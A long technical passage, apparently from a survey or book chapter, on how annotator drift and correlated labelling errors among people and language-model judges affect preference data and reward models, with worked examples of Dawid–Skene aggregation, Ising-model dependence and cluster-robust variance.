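Every possible score keeps the same probability, so the model fits the data equally well whatever dₜ is. Average scores could stay steady because nothing has changed, or because responses have improved while annotators have become stricter. Adding more annotators per response wouldn't distinguish these cases, because dₜ is the same for every annotator.

A length preference that all annotators share doesn't cancel out when they compare two responses, and its size can't be estimated from the labels alone. If the responses are new each week, the preference's change from week to week can't be estimated from the labels either, so annotators coming to prefer longer responses more strongly looks the same in the data as longer responses getting better.

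Using one scoring function for all weeks helps an ordinary reward model avoid this only to the extent that similar responses appear in different weeks. The model must always give the same text the same score, but the text changes too. If a newer version of the policy uses more headings, the model can fit the annotators' growing taste for length partly as a preference for headings.

A Bayesian model will still produce an answer, but its priors determine that answer. If the prior gives every week's responses the same average quality, the model will tend to attribute a common change to the annotators. If the prior makes large changes in annotators very unlikely, the model will tend to attribute the change to the responses.

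Repeating items resolves the ambiguity. A response's quality doesn't change between week one and week ten, so if annotators judge the same item in both weeks, d₁ and d₁₀ must be equal. Forty annotators judge the two repeated anchor items every week, which gives 80 labels a week. If the share choosing the longer response falls from 60% to 40%, the drop is about 2.5 times its standard error, treating the labels as independent. A drop half that size would be hard to distinguish from chance. Annotators may also remember an item they see every week and repeat their first answer, which would hide drift.

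A repeated item can go to a different person. In Uto's experiment, every rater scored all the essays in their own random order, so an essay that one person read on the first day reached someone else on the fourth. Every essay therefore helped to link the days. A preference project could similarly give some comparisons from week one to other annotators in week ten, who would have no earlier answer to remember.

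### Five months of reviews

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) encountered the problem in practice while studying an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist of qualities such as latency and conversation structure. Reviewer A worked on every batch. Reviewer B joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer scored part of one batch.

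Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance in scores across recordings. Including differences between reviewers raised the figure to 16.2%. Most of the increase came from the gap between reviewers A and B, whose scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches.

Time mattered more than the 1.4% might suggest. After adjusting for reviewers, the agent's reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. The raw averages showed almost no trend because the stricter reviewer joined while scores were improving. A change of reviewers can therefore hide or create a trend, even if each reviewer's standards stay the same. Scores from reviewer A alone also rose, which supports the adjustment.

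However, the same rise would appear if A and B had both become more lenient. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that a common drift in standards is "indistinguishable from movement in the agent". Because the checklist and the reviewers stayed the same, they assume that no drift occurred. This rules out some causes of drift, but reviewers can apply the same checklist differently after watching hundreds of interviews.

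Zhang and Esposito's statistical model nearly reverses Uto's. They hold the reviewers' severity fixed and let the agent's reliability follow a random walk, whereas Uto held the quality of the essays fixed and let the raters' severity vary that way. The repeated essays in Uto's experiment justify holding quality fixed, but the justification for holding the reviewers' severity fixed depends on evidence from outside the reviews.

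Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about other technical issues, and the reviewers had no influence on the ticket counts. Scores also improved mainly on the parts of the checklist that engineers had worked on. This makes a real improvement in the interviews likely, but doesn't establish its size. The reviewers' overall impression of the interviews showed no clear trend, and the mix of applicants also changed. For example, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% in March to 27% in May.

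The gap between A and B also varied, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across the nine batches they shared. Chance would not easily explain that much variation, so at least one of them must have changed, though the gap showed no steady trend. Comparing reviewers on the same batches can reveal relative changes like this, but not changes they share.

Zhang and Esposito also calculate how long an evaluation stays useful when the thing it measures keeps changing. They estimate about five weeks for their agent, but call the estimate imprecise. The same calculation works for annotators. In the random-walk example, the variance of the estimated side preference is 0.027 in week ten and grows by 0.01 for each week without new evidence. If the team cares about changes of 0.3, the estimate stays useful for a little over six more weeks, until its variance reaches 0.09 and its standard deviation reaches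 0.3.

### Four explanations for an apparent drift

Suppose choices in the invented dataset gradually shift towards shorter responses. The annotators, the instruction, or the models that write the responses may have changed, or people may really have come to prefer shorter answers. The repeated anchor items help to separate these explanations but aren't enough on their own.

| What changed | Repeated anchor items | Other evidence to look for |
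|---|---|---|
| The models being compared | Choices stay the same | The shift begins when responses from a new version arrive |
| The instruction | Choices change, often abruptly | The date matches new guidance, and only the vendors that received it are affected |
| The annotators' habits | Choices change | People change at different times, and new annotators don't show the shift |
| People's preferences | Choices change, usually slowly | New annotators and users show the same shift |

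Instructions sometimes change informally. If reviewers start praising short answers, annotators will learn a new rule even though nobody has edited the official guidelines. The shift may then look like a change of habit, unless the team keeps the reviewers' comments as well as the guidelines.

The hardest distinction is between habits that annotators pick up on the job and a real change in what people want. A team could separate them by hiring twenty new annotators in week ten from the same pool as before and giving each the original instruction and 100 comparisons from week one. If the new annotators choose the longer response about as often as the original annotators did at the start, the experienced annotators have probably changed their habits by doing the work. If they choose it about as often as the experienced annotators do now, preferences in the pool have probably changed. Twenty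 people would be enough to detect a large shift. If individuals' rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the group's average would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The explanations can also be true at the same time. A new model version may write longer answers, which irritates annotators and leads the team to add a rule against padding. Before correcting any labels, the team has to decide which standard the reward model should follow. If users' tastes have really changed, adjusting the week-ten labels to match week one could introduce an error.

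## Errors that annotators share

Labels may not show a change that affects every annotator or a mistake they all make on a single comparison. When all forty annotators in the invented dataset picked the fluent answer with the wrong date, their labels looked just like those for a comparison they all got right. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that a label is correct only if annotators make mistakes independently.

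### Inferring the right answers from agreement

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates when nobody knows the true labels. Their model assumes that every comparison has a true label and that each annotator has a fixed confusion matrix, a table of the probability of each recorded label given each true one. For a choice between A and B, the table has two free numbers: how often the annotator picks A when A is right, and how often they pick B when B is right. If the two are equal, a single accuracy p describes the annotator.

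The model assumes conditional independence, which means that annotators' answers carry no information about one another once the true label is known. The probability of a set of answers is then a product:

P(all answers | truth) = P(answer 1 | truth) × P(answer 2 | truth) × …

If A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, Bayes' rule turns this product into a weighted vote. The log-odds that A is right equal the sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over the annotators who chose A, minus the same sum over those who chose B. An annotator with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, one with 70% has 0.85, and one with 60% has 0.41. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, the log-odds are 2.20 − 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.94. A is then right with probability 72%, even though two of the three annotators chose B.

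The accuracies are unknown too, so Dawid and Skene use expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current accuracies to calculate the probability of each true label, as above. The maximisation step sets each annotator's accuracy to the average probability that their choices were right. The comparison above would add 0.72 of a right answer to the first annotator's total and 0.28 to each of the others'. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

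The estimates can converge to a local optimum, so the starting values matter, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain. Three annotators who judge enough of the same comparisons can be sufficient to identify the model, except that swapping the two true labels and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p fits the data equally well. The analyst therefore has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

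Dawid and Skene's method often beats a simple majority vote on real crowd labels. Ibrahim and colleagues list results for three datasets, on which it reduced the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0%, from 21.3% to 12.0%, and from 10.3% to 7.3%. In theory, if the method's model holds and the annotators' accuracies are known, the error rate falls exponentially as annotators are added.

The method needs several labels for the same comparison, so it can't use the 18,000 ordinary comparisons in the invented dataset. It can use only the 32 different anchor items.

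### Difficulty alone makes errors correlate

Conditional independence can fail even when annotators work alone and share no misconceptions. Suppose each annotator is wrong on 5% of easy comparisons and 35% of hard ones, and half the comparisons are hard, so the overall error rate is 20%. If one annotator gets a comparison wrong, the comparison is probably hard, and the chance that the next annotator also gets it wrong rises to 31%. The correlation between their errors is 0.14.

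*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that, for programs that grade language models' answers, a correlation calculated over easy and hard prompts together doesn't show that errors are dependent once the prompt is fixed. The distinction matters to an annotation team because the remedies differ. Adding annotators will eventually settle a hard comparison if each of them is right 65% of the time, but not one that most people get wrong.

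### How much averaging can remove

Let each annotator's error on a comparison be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, with variance s². Suppose every pair of annotators has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the average error of k annotators contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

[ k·s² + k(k − 1)·ρs² ] / k² = s² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/k ].

As k grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero while the first stays the same, so the variance can't fall below ρs², however many annotators the team hires.

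Independent errors would give a variance of s²/n for n annotators. Setting this equal to the expression above gives the effective number of labels:

n = k / [ 1 + (k − 1)ρ ].

The equivalent number of independent annotators cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between annotators' errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the limit is ten. Twenty annotators are then equivalent to 6.9 independent ones, and forty to 8.2. If the forty came equally from two vendors, with a correlation of 0.1 within each vendor and none between them, they would be equivalent to 13.8.

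Correlation matters much less in small panels, since two annotators with a correlation of 0.1 are still equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* predicts the same pattern for people who estimate quantities. In a large crowd, independent estimates would fall on both sides of the true value, so their errors would cancel out, while correlated estimates tend to fall on the same side.

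A larger panel can also look more reliable than it is. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would. Comparing the evaluators with one another can't reveal this bias, just as it can't reveal a shared taste for length, but Arbuzov points out that testing them on cases with known answers can.

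### When unanimity becomes a warning

Suppose five annotators, each right 80% of the time, all choose A. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and the probability that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.0003. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability

0.328 / (0.328 + 0.0003) = 99.9%.

Now suppose that 10% of comparisons mislead everyone, as the question about the date did. For overall accuracy to stay at 80%, annotators must be right on 8/9 of the remaining comparisons, or 89%, where their errors are still independent. The two ways of being unanimous now have these probabilities:

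all five right: 0.9 × (8/9)⁵ = 0.499

all five wrong: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)⁵ = 0.100.

A unanimous answer is right with probability 0.499/0.599, or 83%.

With twenty annotators, the probability that all are right falls to 0.9 × (8/9)²⁰, or 0.085, because at least one of them will usually make a mistake. The probability that all are wrong stays at 0.100, because every annotator gets a misleading comparison wrong. A unanimous answer from twenty annotators is therefore right only 46% of the time. A vote of 19 to 1 would be far more likely to be right, because it can come only from an ordinary comparison.

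Dawid and Skene's method would not detect the problem. With enough annotators, it would count their answers to the misleading comparisons as correct and estimate everyone's accuracy at near 90%, so it would assign an even higher probability that a unanimous vote is right.

The correlation between errors in this example is 0.44, but the correlation alone doesn't determine how far to trust a vote. Suppose instead that annotators are always right on 60% of comparisons and each toss their own coin on the rest. Each annotator is still right 80% of the time, and the correlation is 0.375.

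| | Independent errors | Coin tosses on 40% | Everyone misled on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.375 | 0.44 |
| Majority of five is right | 94% | 80% | 89% |
| Five unanimous annotators are right | 99.9% | 98% | 83% |
| Twenty unanimous annotators are right | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 46% |

Random guessing by annotators reduces the accuracy of the majority vote more than misleading comparisons do, but it hardly ever produces a unanimous mistake. When comparisons are misleading, the team can't tell which votes are affected.

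Real comparisons rarely mislead everyone. If the misleading tenth of comparisons misled each annotator 90% of the time, with overall accuracy still at 80%, a unanimous vote of twenty would be right 85% of the time. Unanimous votes would be wrong more often than right only with at least 88 annotators, compared with 19 in the original example. If misleading comparisons mislead people less reliably than people judge ordinary ones correctly, a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong with any number of annotators.

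### A hidden common factor

One remedy is to add the common cause to the model. Each comparison gets a hidden quantity z that affects every annotator, and the answers need to be independent only once both z and the true label are known. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, analyse a version in which

log-odds that annotator j votes for A = bⱼ + aⱼy + λⱼz.

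Here y is 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right, and λⱼ measures how strongly annotator j responds to the common factor z, which is normally distributed with mean zero and independent of y.

Suppose A is always the longer response, and z is how impressive its extra length looks. With made-up values of b = −1.39 and λ = 2, an annotator wrongly picks the longer response 20% of the time when z is 0, and 83% of the time when z is 1.5. The analyst doesn't observe z, so they average the probability of the votes over its possible values. Agreement among annotators is then weaker evidence than it would be under conditional independence, because a large z could also have produced it.

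A related model described by Ibrahim and colleagues sorts annotators into groups. Each group has its own hidden answer, which its members reproduce with individual mistakes, and these hidden answers are independent given the truth. An algorithm first finds the groups from the correlations between annotators' answers, then applies Dawid and Skene's method within each group and combines the results. In a simulated experiment, this was more accurate than ignoring the groups.

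The two vendors in the invented dataset are natural groups, but two may be too few. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows any dependence within a group but needs at least three conditionally independent groups. The third could be a language model, whose errors may differ in kind from people's, as long as the human annotators don't see its answers. Two accurate sources can still fail on the same few items, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee independence.

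Even the right model can't always distinguish a correct label from a shared error. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) study reviewers who check an existing label, such as a preference for the longer of two responses. They track two explanations for each approval: the label is right, or it is wrong and a shared bias supports it. They prove that a method that assumes conditional independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that if reviewers approve equally often under both explanations, collecting more approvals can't distinguish the two.

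The earlier example reaches this point if each annotator is wrong on misleading comparisons 8/9 of the time, the same rate at which they are right on ordinary ones. The votes on the two kinds of comparison then look the same, so a unanimous answer is right 90% of the time whether it comes from five annotators or five hundred.

### The Ising model of pairwise dependence

Another remedy describes directly which annotators tend to agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues borrow the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let Jⱼ be 1 if annotator j votes for A and 0 if they vote for B. The probability of a set of votes, given the true label y, is proportional to

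exp( Σⱼ hⱼ(y)Jⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ Wⱼₖ(y)JⱼJₖ ).

The number hⱼ(y) describes annotator j's own leaning when the true label is y. Wⱼₖ(y) is positive if annotators j and k tend to vote for A together and negative if they tend not to. With π for the prior probability that A is right, the log-odds that A is right are

log( π/(1 − π) ) + Σⱼ [hⱼ(1) − hⱼ(0)]Jⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ [Wⱼₖ(1) − Wⱼₖ(0)]JⱼJₖ + a constant.

If W is the same for both true labels, the last sum is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights can differ greatly from those that conditional independence would give. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the first of three annotators votes for B and the other two vote for A. Each annotator's true error rates alone would give A a 97% chance of being right, but the correct figure is 4%.

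That example is extreme because two of its three annotators are wrong most of the time and its pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all eight possible patterns, the rule that assumes independence is wrong on about 16% of items, and the best rule is wrong on about 14%.

If W depends on the true label, a weighted vote is no longer enough, and the best rule has to consider which annotators agree. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the difference between the best rule and a weighted vote can persist with any number of annotators. In a made-up example that fits their theorem, 30% of a very large panel votes for A when B is right. When A is right, 90% usually vote for A, but on a fifth of these comparisons a shared mistake means that only 10% do.

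Each annotator is better than chance, voting for A 74% of the time when A is right and 30% of the time when B is right. A rule that assumes independence counts a 10% vote for A as overwhelming evidence for B, so it is wrong on a fifth of the comparisons where A is right, or 10% of all comparisons if A and B are right equally often. The best rule chooses A in these cases, because a vote this low for A never occurs when B is right. As the panel grows, the best rule's error rate falls to zero, while the other rule's stays at 10%.

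The theorem assumes that the analyst already knows these patterns, and Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover the algorithm that has to estimate them. They tested that algorithm on six language models' votes on whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. They gave it only the votes and used the true labels to measure its accuracy.

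| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model, W depends on the true label | 90% | 79% | 68% |
| Ising model, same W for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |

These gains are substantial, but they may not carry over to preference data. If software randomly decides which response to call A, swapping the names reverses the true label and every vote. Two annotators who agreed before the swap still agree after it, so W must be the same for both labels, and the best Ising rule is a weighted vote. To use the more flexible model, a team would have to name the responses by some feature, such as by always calling the longer one A.

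Estimating a separate W for each pair also becomes harder with more annotators. Six judges form 15 pairs, but forty annotators form 780, and the 32 anchor items are too few to estimate that many values. A common factor needs only one extra number, λⱼ, per annotator. When the factor's influence is weak, it produces nearly the same dependence as an Ising model with Wⱼₖ = λⱼλₖ.

### Correlated errors among language-model judges

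The most detailed measurements of shared error on judging tasks come from language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as right.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

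Ambiguous sentences explain part of the correlation, because the most common human answer isn't always the only reasonable one. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kohli also grouped the items by how much people disagreed and shuffled each model's errors within the groups, which left a correlation of just 0.06. That figure probably understates how much difficulty contributes, since an item can be hard for language models and easy for people.

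Other studies of language models have found similar correlations, including on preference pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared smaller open models with leading commercial ones. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check facts about products.

| Study | Task | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
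|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Preference pairs | 9 models | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Preference pairs | 5 open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Preference pairs | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product facts | 7 models, 3 prompts each | 0.36 | 2.6 |

GPT, Claude and Grok were each right on 91–93% of the preference pairs, but their errors coincided far more often than those of the open models. A mixed panel of six commercial and five open models had an effective number of 3.8, compared with 1.4 for GPT, Claude and Grok. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because its weaker models made more mistakes.

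The effective number is also a poor guide to how far to trust unanimity. Scarinci and colleagues had an expert check 100 product facts on which all 21 judge configurations agreed, and the expert overturned none of them. The sample included only cases where the judges also agreed with the data generator's intended label, which makes errors less likely. The task probably matters too. A question such as whether a product description mentions a silver finish is seldom misleading, so most of the shared errors on this task may resemble the coin tosses in the earlier example.

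Kohli tried several ways of combining the nine models' votes and gained little. On the sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time and a simple majority 72.0%. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. This is too strong as a general rule, because the effective number of votes describes only a plain average. The Ising model whose W depends on the true label used the pattern of agreement to beat a weighted vote by 7 or 8 percentage points, though on different data.

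Nobody has established why the models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge made correlated errors when applying written scoring guides. The cause could be shared training, overly literal reading, or conventions that the human raters followed but that weren't in the guides. In the last case, careful new human annotators might make the same "errors".

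### What is known about people

Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of task, which corresponds to error correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. By this estimate people seem much more independent than language models, but the calculation drew ten labels per item from the pooled answers of a hundred people, without following individuals from item to item. It also counted the most common human answer as right, so the figures don't measure how often most people are wrong together. If 70 of the 100 people had made the same mistake, the other 30 would have been counted as wrong.

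Vision researchers have followed individuals. They use a measure called error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains as

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The overlap is the share of items on which two people are both right or both wrong. The expected overlap is what their accuracies would produce if their errors were independent. Two people with 80% accuracy have an expected overlap of 68%, so an observed overlap of 84% gives a κ of 0.5. For two people with equal accuracy, κ equals the correlation between their errors.

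In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), ten people did a visual task that depended on how they grouped parts of an image. The average κ over all 45 pairs was 0.489 (range 0.150 to 0.812). If their accuracies were about equal, the ten were equivalent to 1.9 independent observers. People can therefore share errors as strongly as language models do, at least when the task relies on perception that most people share. Choosing the better of two written answers may depend more on knowledge and taste, which vary more between people.

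Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk noted that no one had directly measured the correlation among preference annotators, and this still seems to be true. There is indirect evidence that some errors go in the same direction. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preference labels, for choices that seemed to reward length or flattery. Four people then judged the selected pairs again without seeing the original labels. The study concludes that such biases are "not uncommon", but it selected suspicious labels, so its results don't show how often the biases occur in the whole dataset.

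People may not share every bias of language models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that language models used as judges preferred the more flattering of two responses about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about 50% of the time. The even split could mean that people were indifferent to flattery or that two groups had opposite tastes.

### Annotators who use a language model

Annotators may increasingly see a language model's suggestion before they answer, which gives their errors a new common source. People working separately will make the same error if they leave the same wrong suggestion in place. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) had people correct labels that an AI system had filled in, and found a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected to save work. People's attitudes towards AI affected how they treated the suggestions, while bonuses for the best performers made little difference.

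Suggestions from a language model can make every annotator more accurate and still make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose five annotators are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is wrong on 5.8% of comparisons. Now they all see suggestions from one model that is right 90% of the time, and each annotator accepts a random half of them without thinking. Individual accuracy rises to 85%, but the correlation between their errors rises from zero to 0.18, and the majority is now wrong on 7.6% of comparisons.

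Screening annotators may not reduce the errors they share. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which crowd workers labelled quotations with or without a language model's suggestions. The experiment tested applicants on questions that earlier workers had largely agreed on. For one set of quotations, 13 or 14 of 15 workers had given the same answer. Such a test screens out people who haven't understood the task, but like any filter based on agreement, it could also reject someone who avoided a shared mistake.

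When each comparison has only one label, the suggestions in the made-up example can't make a majority vote worse, and they would reduce the error rate from 20% to 15%. But 40% of the remaining errors would be in the tenth of comparisons where the language model was wrong. On those comparisons, 60% of the labels would be wrong, so a reward model could learn the language model's mistakes as if they were human preferences.

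## What structured error does to a reward model and the policy trained on it

Label flips that are equally likely whichever response is better shrink the differences between a reward model's scores, and errors that vary in direction between annotators make the scores less precise. When most annotators err in the same direction, the error becomes part of the reward, and training the policy can amplify it.

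### Independent flips shrink score differences

Suppose careful annotators would choose response A over B with probability p, and each label flips with probability e. The expected share of labels for A is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

At a flip rate of 14%, an 80% preference becomes 71.6% in the labels (0.14 + 0.72 × 0.8). The fitted score difference falls from 1.39 (log(0.8/0.2)) to 0.92 (log(0.716/0.284)), but its sign stays the same at any flip rate below 50%.

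Large differences shrink more than small ones. Near an even split, the difference shrinks by 28%, but for a 99% preference it falls from 4.60 to 1.76. Even a response that everyone should choose gets only 86% of the labels, which corresponds to a difference of 1.82.

This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose annotators compare A with B, A with X, and X with C. A is better than B by 3, A is better than X by 1.4, and X is better than C by 1.4. C is therefore 2.8 below A and 0.2 above B. If 14% of the labels are flipped, the fitted difference is 1.56 between A and B and about 0.93 for each of the two steps from A to C. C is then 1.87 below A, so the fitted scores put B above C.

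Reward models depend on such indirect links because most responses appear in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a model that matches nearly all the labels will usually order responses correctly. But when 14% of the labels are flipped, a model can match nearly all of them only by learning the flipped ones too. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that the order can also depend on the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss for reward models lacks a symmetry that would guarantee the correct order, which is one reason some researchers propose corrected losses.

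Smaller score differences affect the policy much as a higher penalty τ for moving away from the reference policy would. A developer can partly compensate by lowering τ, but one value of τ can't correct for flip rates that differ between topics. If annotators flip 5% of labels on recipes and 30% on medical questions, an 80% preference becomes a score difference of 1.21 for recipes and 0.49 for medical questions. Training would then improve the recipes much more than the medical answers.

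### How many extra labels flips cost

On close comparisons, flipping a fraction e of the labels reduces each label's average push towards the right scores to 1 − 2e of its former size, while the labels vary as much as before. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies trained directly on comparisons. To recover the lost precision, a team needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is about 1.9 times as many at 14% flips and 25 times at 40%.

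In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) derive the same dependence on the flip rate for data in which the two kinds of example are hard to tell apart. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on statements about AI behaviour after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. For statements about making "acausal trades", the model's representations of the two classes were far apart, and accuracy held steady until the flip rate was fairly high. Accuracy fell at a lower flip rate for statements about removing safety precautions, where the representations were closer together. Judging short statements is much simpler than choosing between two long answers, so the flip rates at which accuracy fell may not carry over to preference data.

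Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when flip rates vary between labels, with the average rate in place of e. By that reasoning, the harm from a burst of random clicking depends mostly on how many flips it adds. They expect more harm when flips fall in the worst possible places, as when a burst covers all the comparisons about doses.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with some of the labels replaced by random ones, then tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known better answers. The models chose the better answer 80.4% of the time with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half, and 72.2% with three quarters. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels resembles flipping 25% of them. Accuracy fell more on the benchmark's difficult chat questions, from 67.8% with a quarter of the labels replaced to 54.8%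 with three quarters.

### When correlated errors cost precision

Errors that cluster within an annotator can make the fitted scores less precise, but only if they tend to push the same weight in the same direction. During a burst of random clicking, one flipped label makes another more likely but doesn't predict which kind of response the next flip will favour. A side preference, by contrast, pushes all of an annotator's labels towards the same side of the screen.

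To see when this matters, let x be the difference in some feature between the left and right responses, with an average of zero over the dataset. Let u be the label's error, meaning 1 or 0 for a choice of the left or right response, minus the probability of choosing the left. In a linear approximation, the fitted weight on the feature misses its true value by

Σ xᵢuᵢ / Σ xᵢ².

Suppose an annotator gives m labels. Let ρₓ be the correlation between the values of x in two of that annotator's comparisons, and ρₑ the correlation between the two errors. The variance of the annotator's total Σxu contains m terms for single labels, each equal to sₓ²sᵤ², the variance of x times the variance of u. It also contains m(m − 1) terms for pairs of different labels, each equal on average to ρₓsₓ² × ρₑsᵤ². Together they give

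m · sₓ²sᵤ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ].

The part before the bracket is the variance under independent errors, and the bracket is the factor by which clustering inflates it. Economists call this the Moulton factor. With 500 labels per annotator and ρₑ = 0.05, it is 1 when random assignment makes ρₓ zero, about 6 when ρₓ is 0.2, and about 26 when ρₓ is 1. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) describes a study of 18,946 Americans' earnings in which errors within a state had a correlation of only 0.032. For a feature that was the same for everyone in a state, the variance estimate was still 13.3 times too small without the correction.

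A factor of 6 could arise in the invented dataset if the software didn't balance left and right placement for each annotator. The feature here is whether the newest model wrote the left or the right response. Suppose half the annotators see that model on the left 72% of the time and the other half see it there 28% of the time, which makes ρₓ about 0.2. Within each group, half the annotators lean left by 11 percentage points and half lean right by as much, which makes ρₑ about 0.05. The 20,000 labels are then worth about 3,300 independent ones for estimating the newest model's advantage. These leanings add no bias, because leaning left is equally common in both groups.

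Correlated errors can improve precision if every annotator gets the same balance of comparisons. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation with 40 groups of ten observations and an error correlation of 0.77 within groups. Compared with independent errors, the variance of the estimate was 7.94 times as high for a feature that differed only between groups, but 0.23 times as high for one that varied only within them. In the second case, each group's shared error cancels because it adds equally to observations with high and low values of the feature.

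Random assignment doesn't remove every effect of clustering, because some annotators' errors depend on the feature itself. If one annotator likes length more than average, each of their labels pushes the length weight up, whichever side the longer response is on. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) therefore gives the factor as 1 + (m − 1)ρₛ, where ρₛ is the correlation between the products xu, and notes that even a very small correlation matters when groups are large.

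In the invented dataset, suppose the two responses typically differ by 100 words and annotators' length weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 per hundred words. If all annotators had the same taste, 20,000 labels would give the average length weight a standard error of about 0.016. Differences in taste raise the standard error to about 0.035 and make the variance five times as large, although ρₛ is only 0.008. If the team wants to know the average taste of the pool the annotators came from, more labels from the same forty people can't reduce the standard error below 0.2/√40, or 0.032.

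### Eight systems and three annotators

A study of emojis shows how much can depend on whether one treats annotators as a sample from a larger pool. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models express the emotion of sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for the same 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 scores. Because each annotator scored every model, an annotator's general severity could not favour any model.

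The researchers tested for differences between models with an F-test, which divides the variation between the models' averages by a measure of noise. They first measured noise as the variation left after accounting for models, sentences and annotators. This gave a ratio of 18.62 (p < 10⁻¹⁶), and a conventional analysis found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models.

The leftover variation is a suitable measure of noise for conclusions about what these three annotators think. Generalising to other Bangla speakers requires allowing for annotators who prefer different models, so Sadab and Sakhawat divided by the system-by-annotator variation, which measures how far annotators disagree about the models. The ratio fell to 0.59, the p-value rose to 0.76, and no two models differed significantly.

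The ranking depended heavily on the choice of annotators. Removing one annotator changed the winner in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of annotators and last with another. The models may still differ in quality, since a test with only three annotators has little power to detect real differences.

Scoring more sentences would not have solved the problem, because each annotator's taste stays the same from sentence to sentence. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators, but this seems too low. They appear to treat the observed differences between the models' averages as real, although disagreement between annotators alone would typically produce larger differences.

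Annotators also differed in how much they liked extra emojis. Each additional emoji raised one annotator's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, but had no clear effect on the third's. Models that used more emojis scored higher on average, and the number of emojis accounted for 79% of the variation in scores between models. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

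The study covers one language, and its annotators scored outputs instead of choosing between two. But a reward model fitted to the three annotators' scores would probably have learned to score outputs higher for extra emojis, even though one of the three didn't.

### How a shared preference becomes part of the reward

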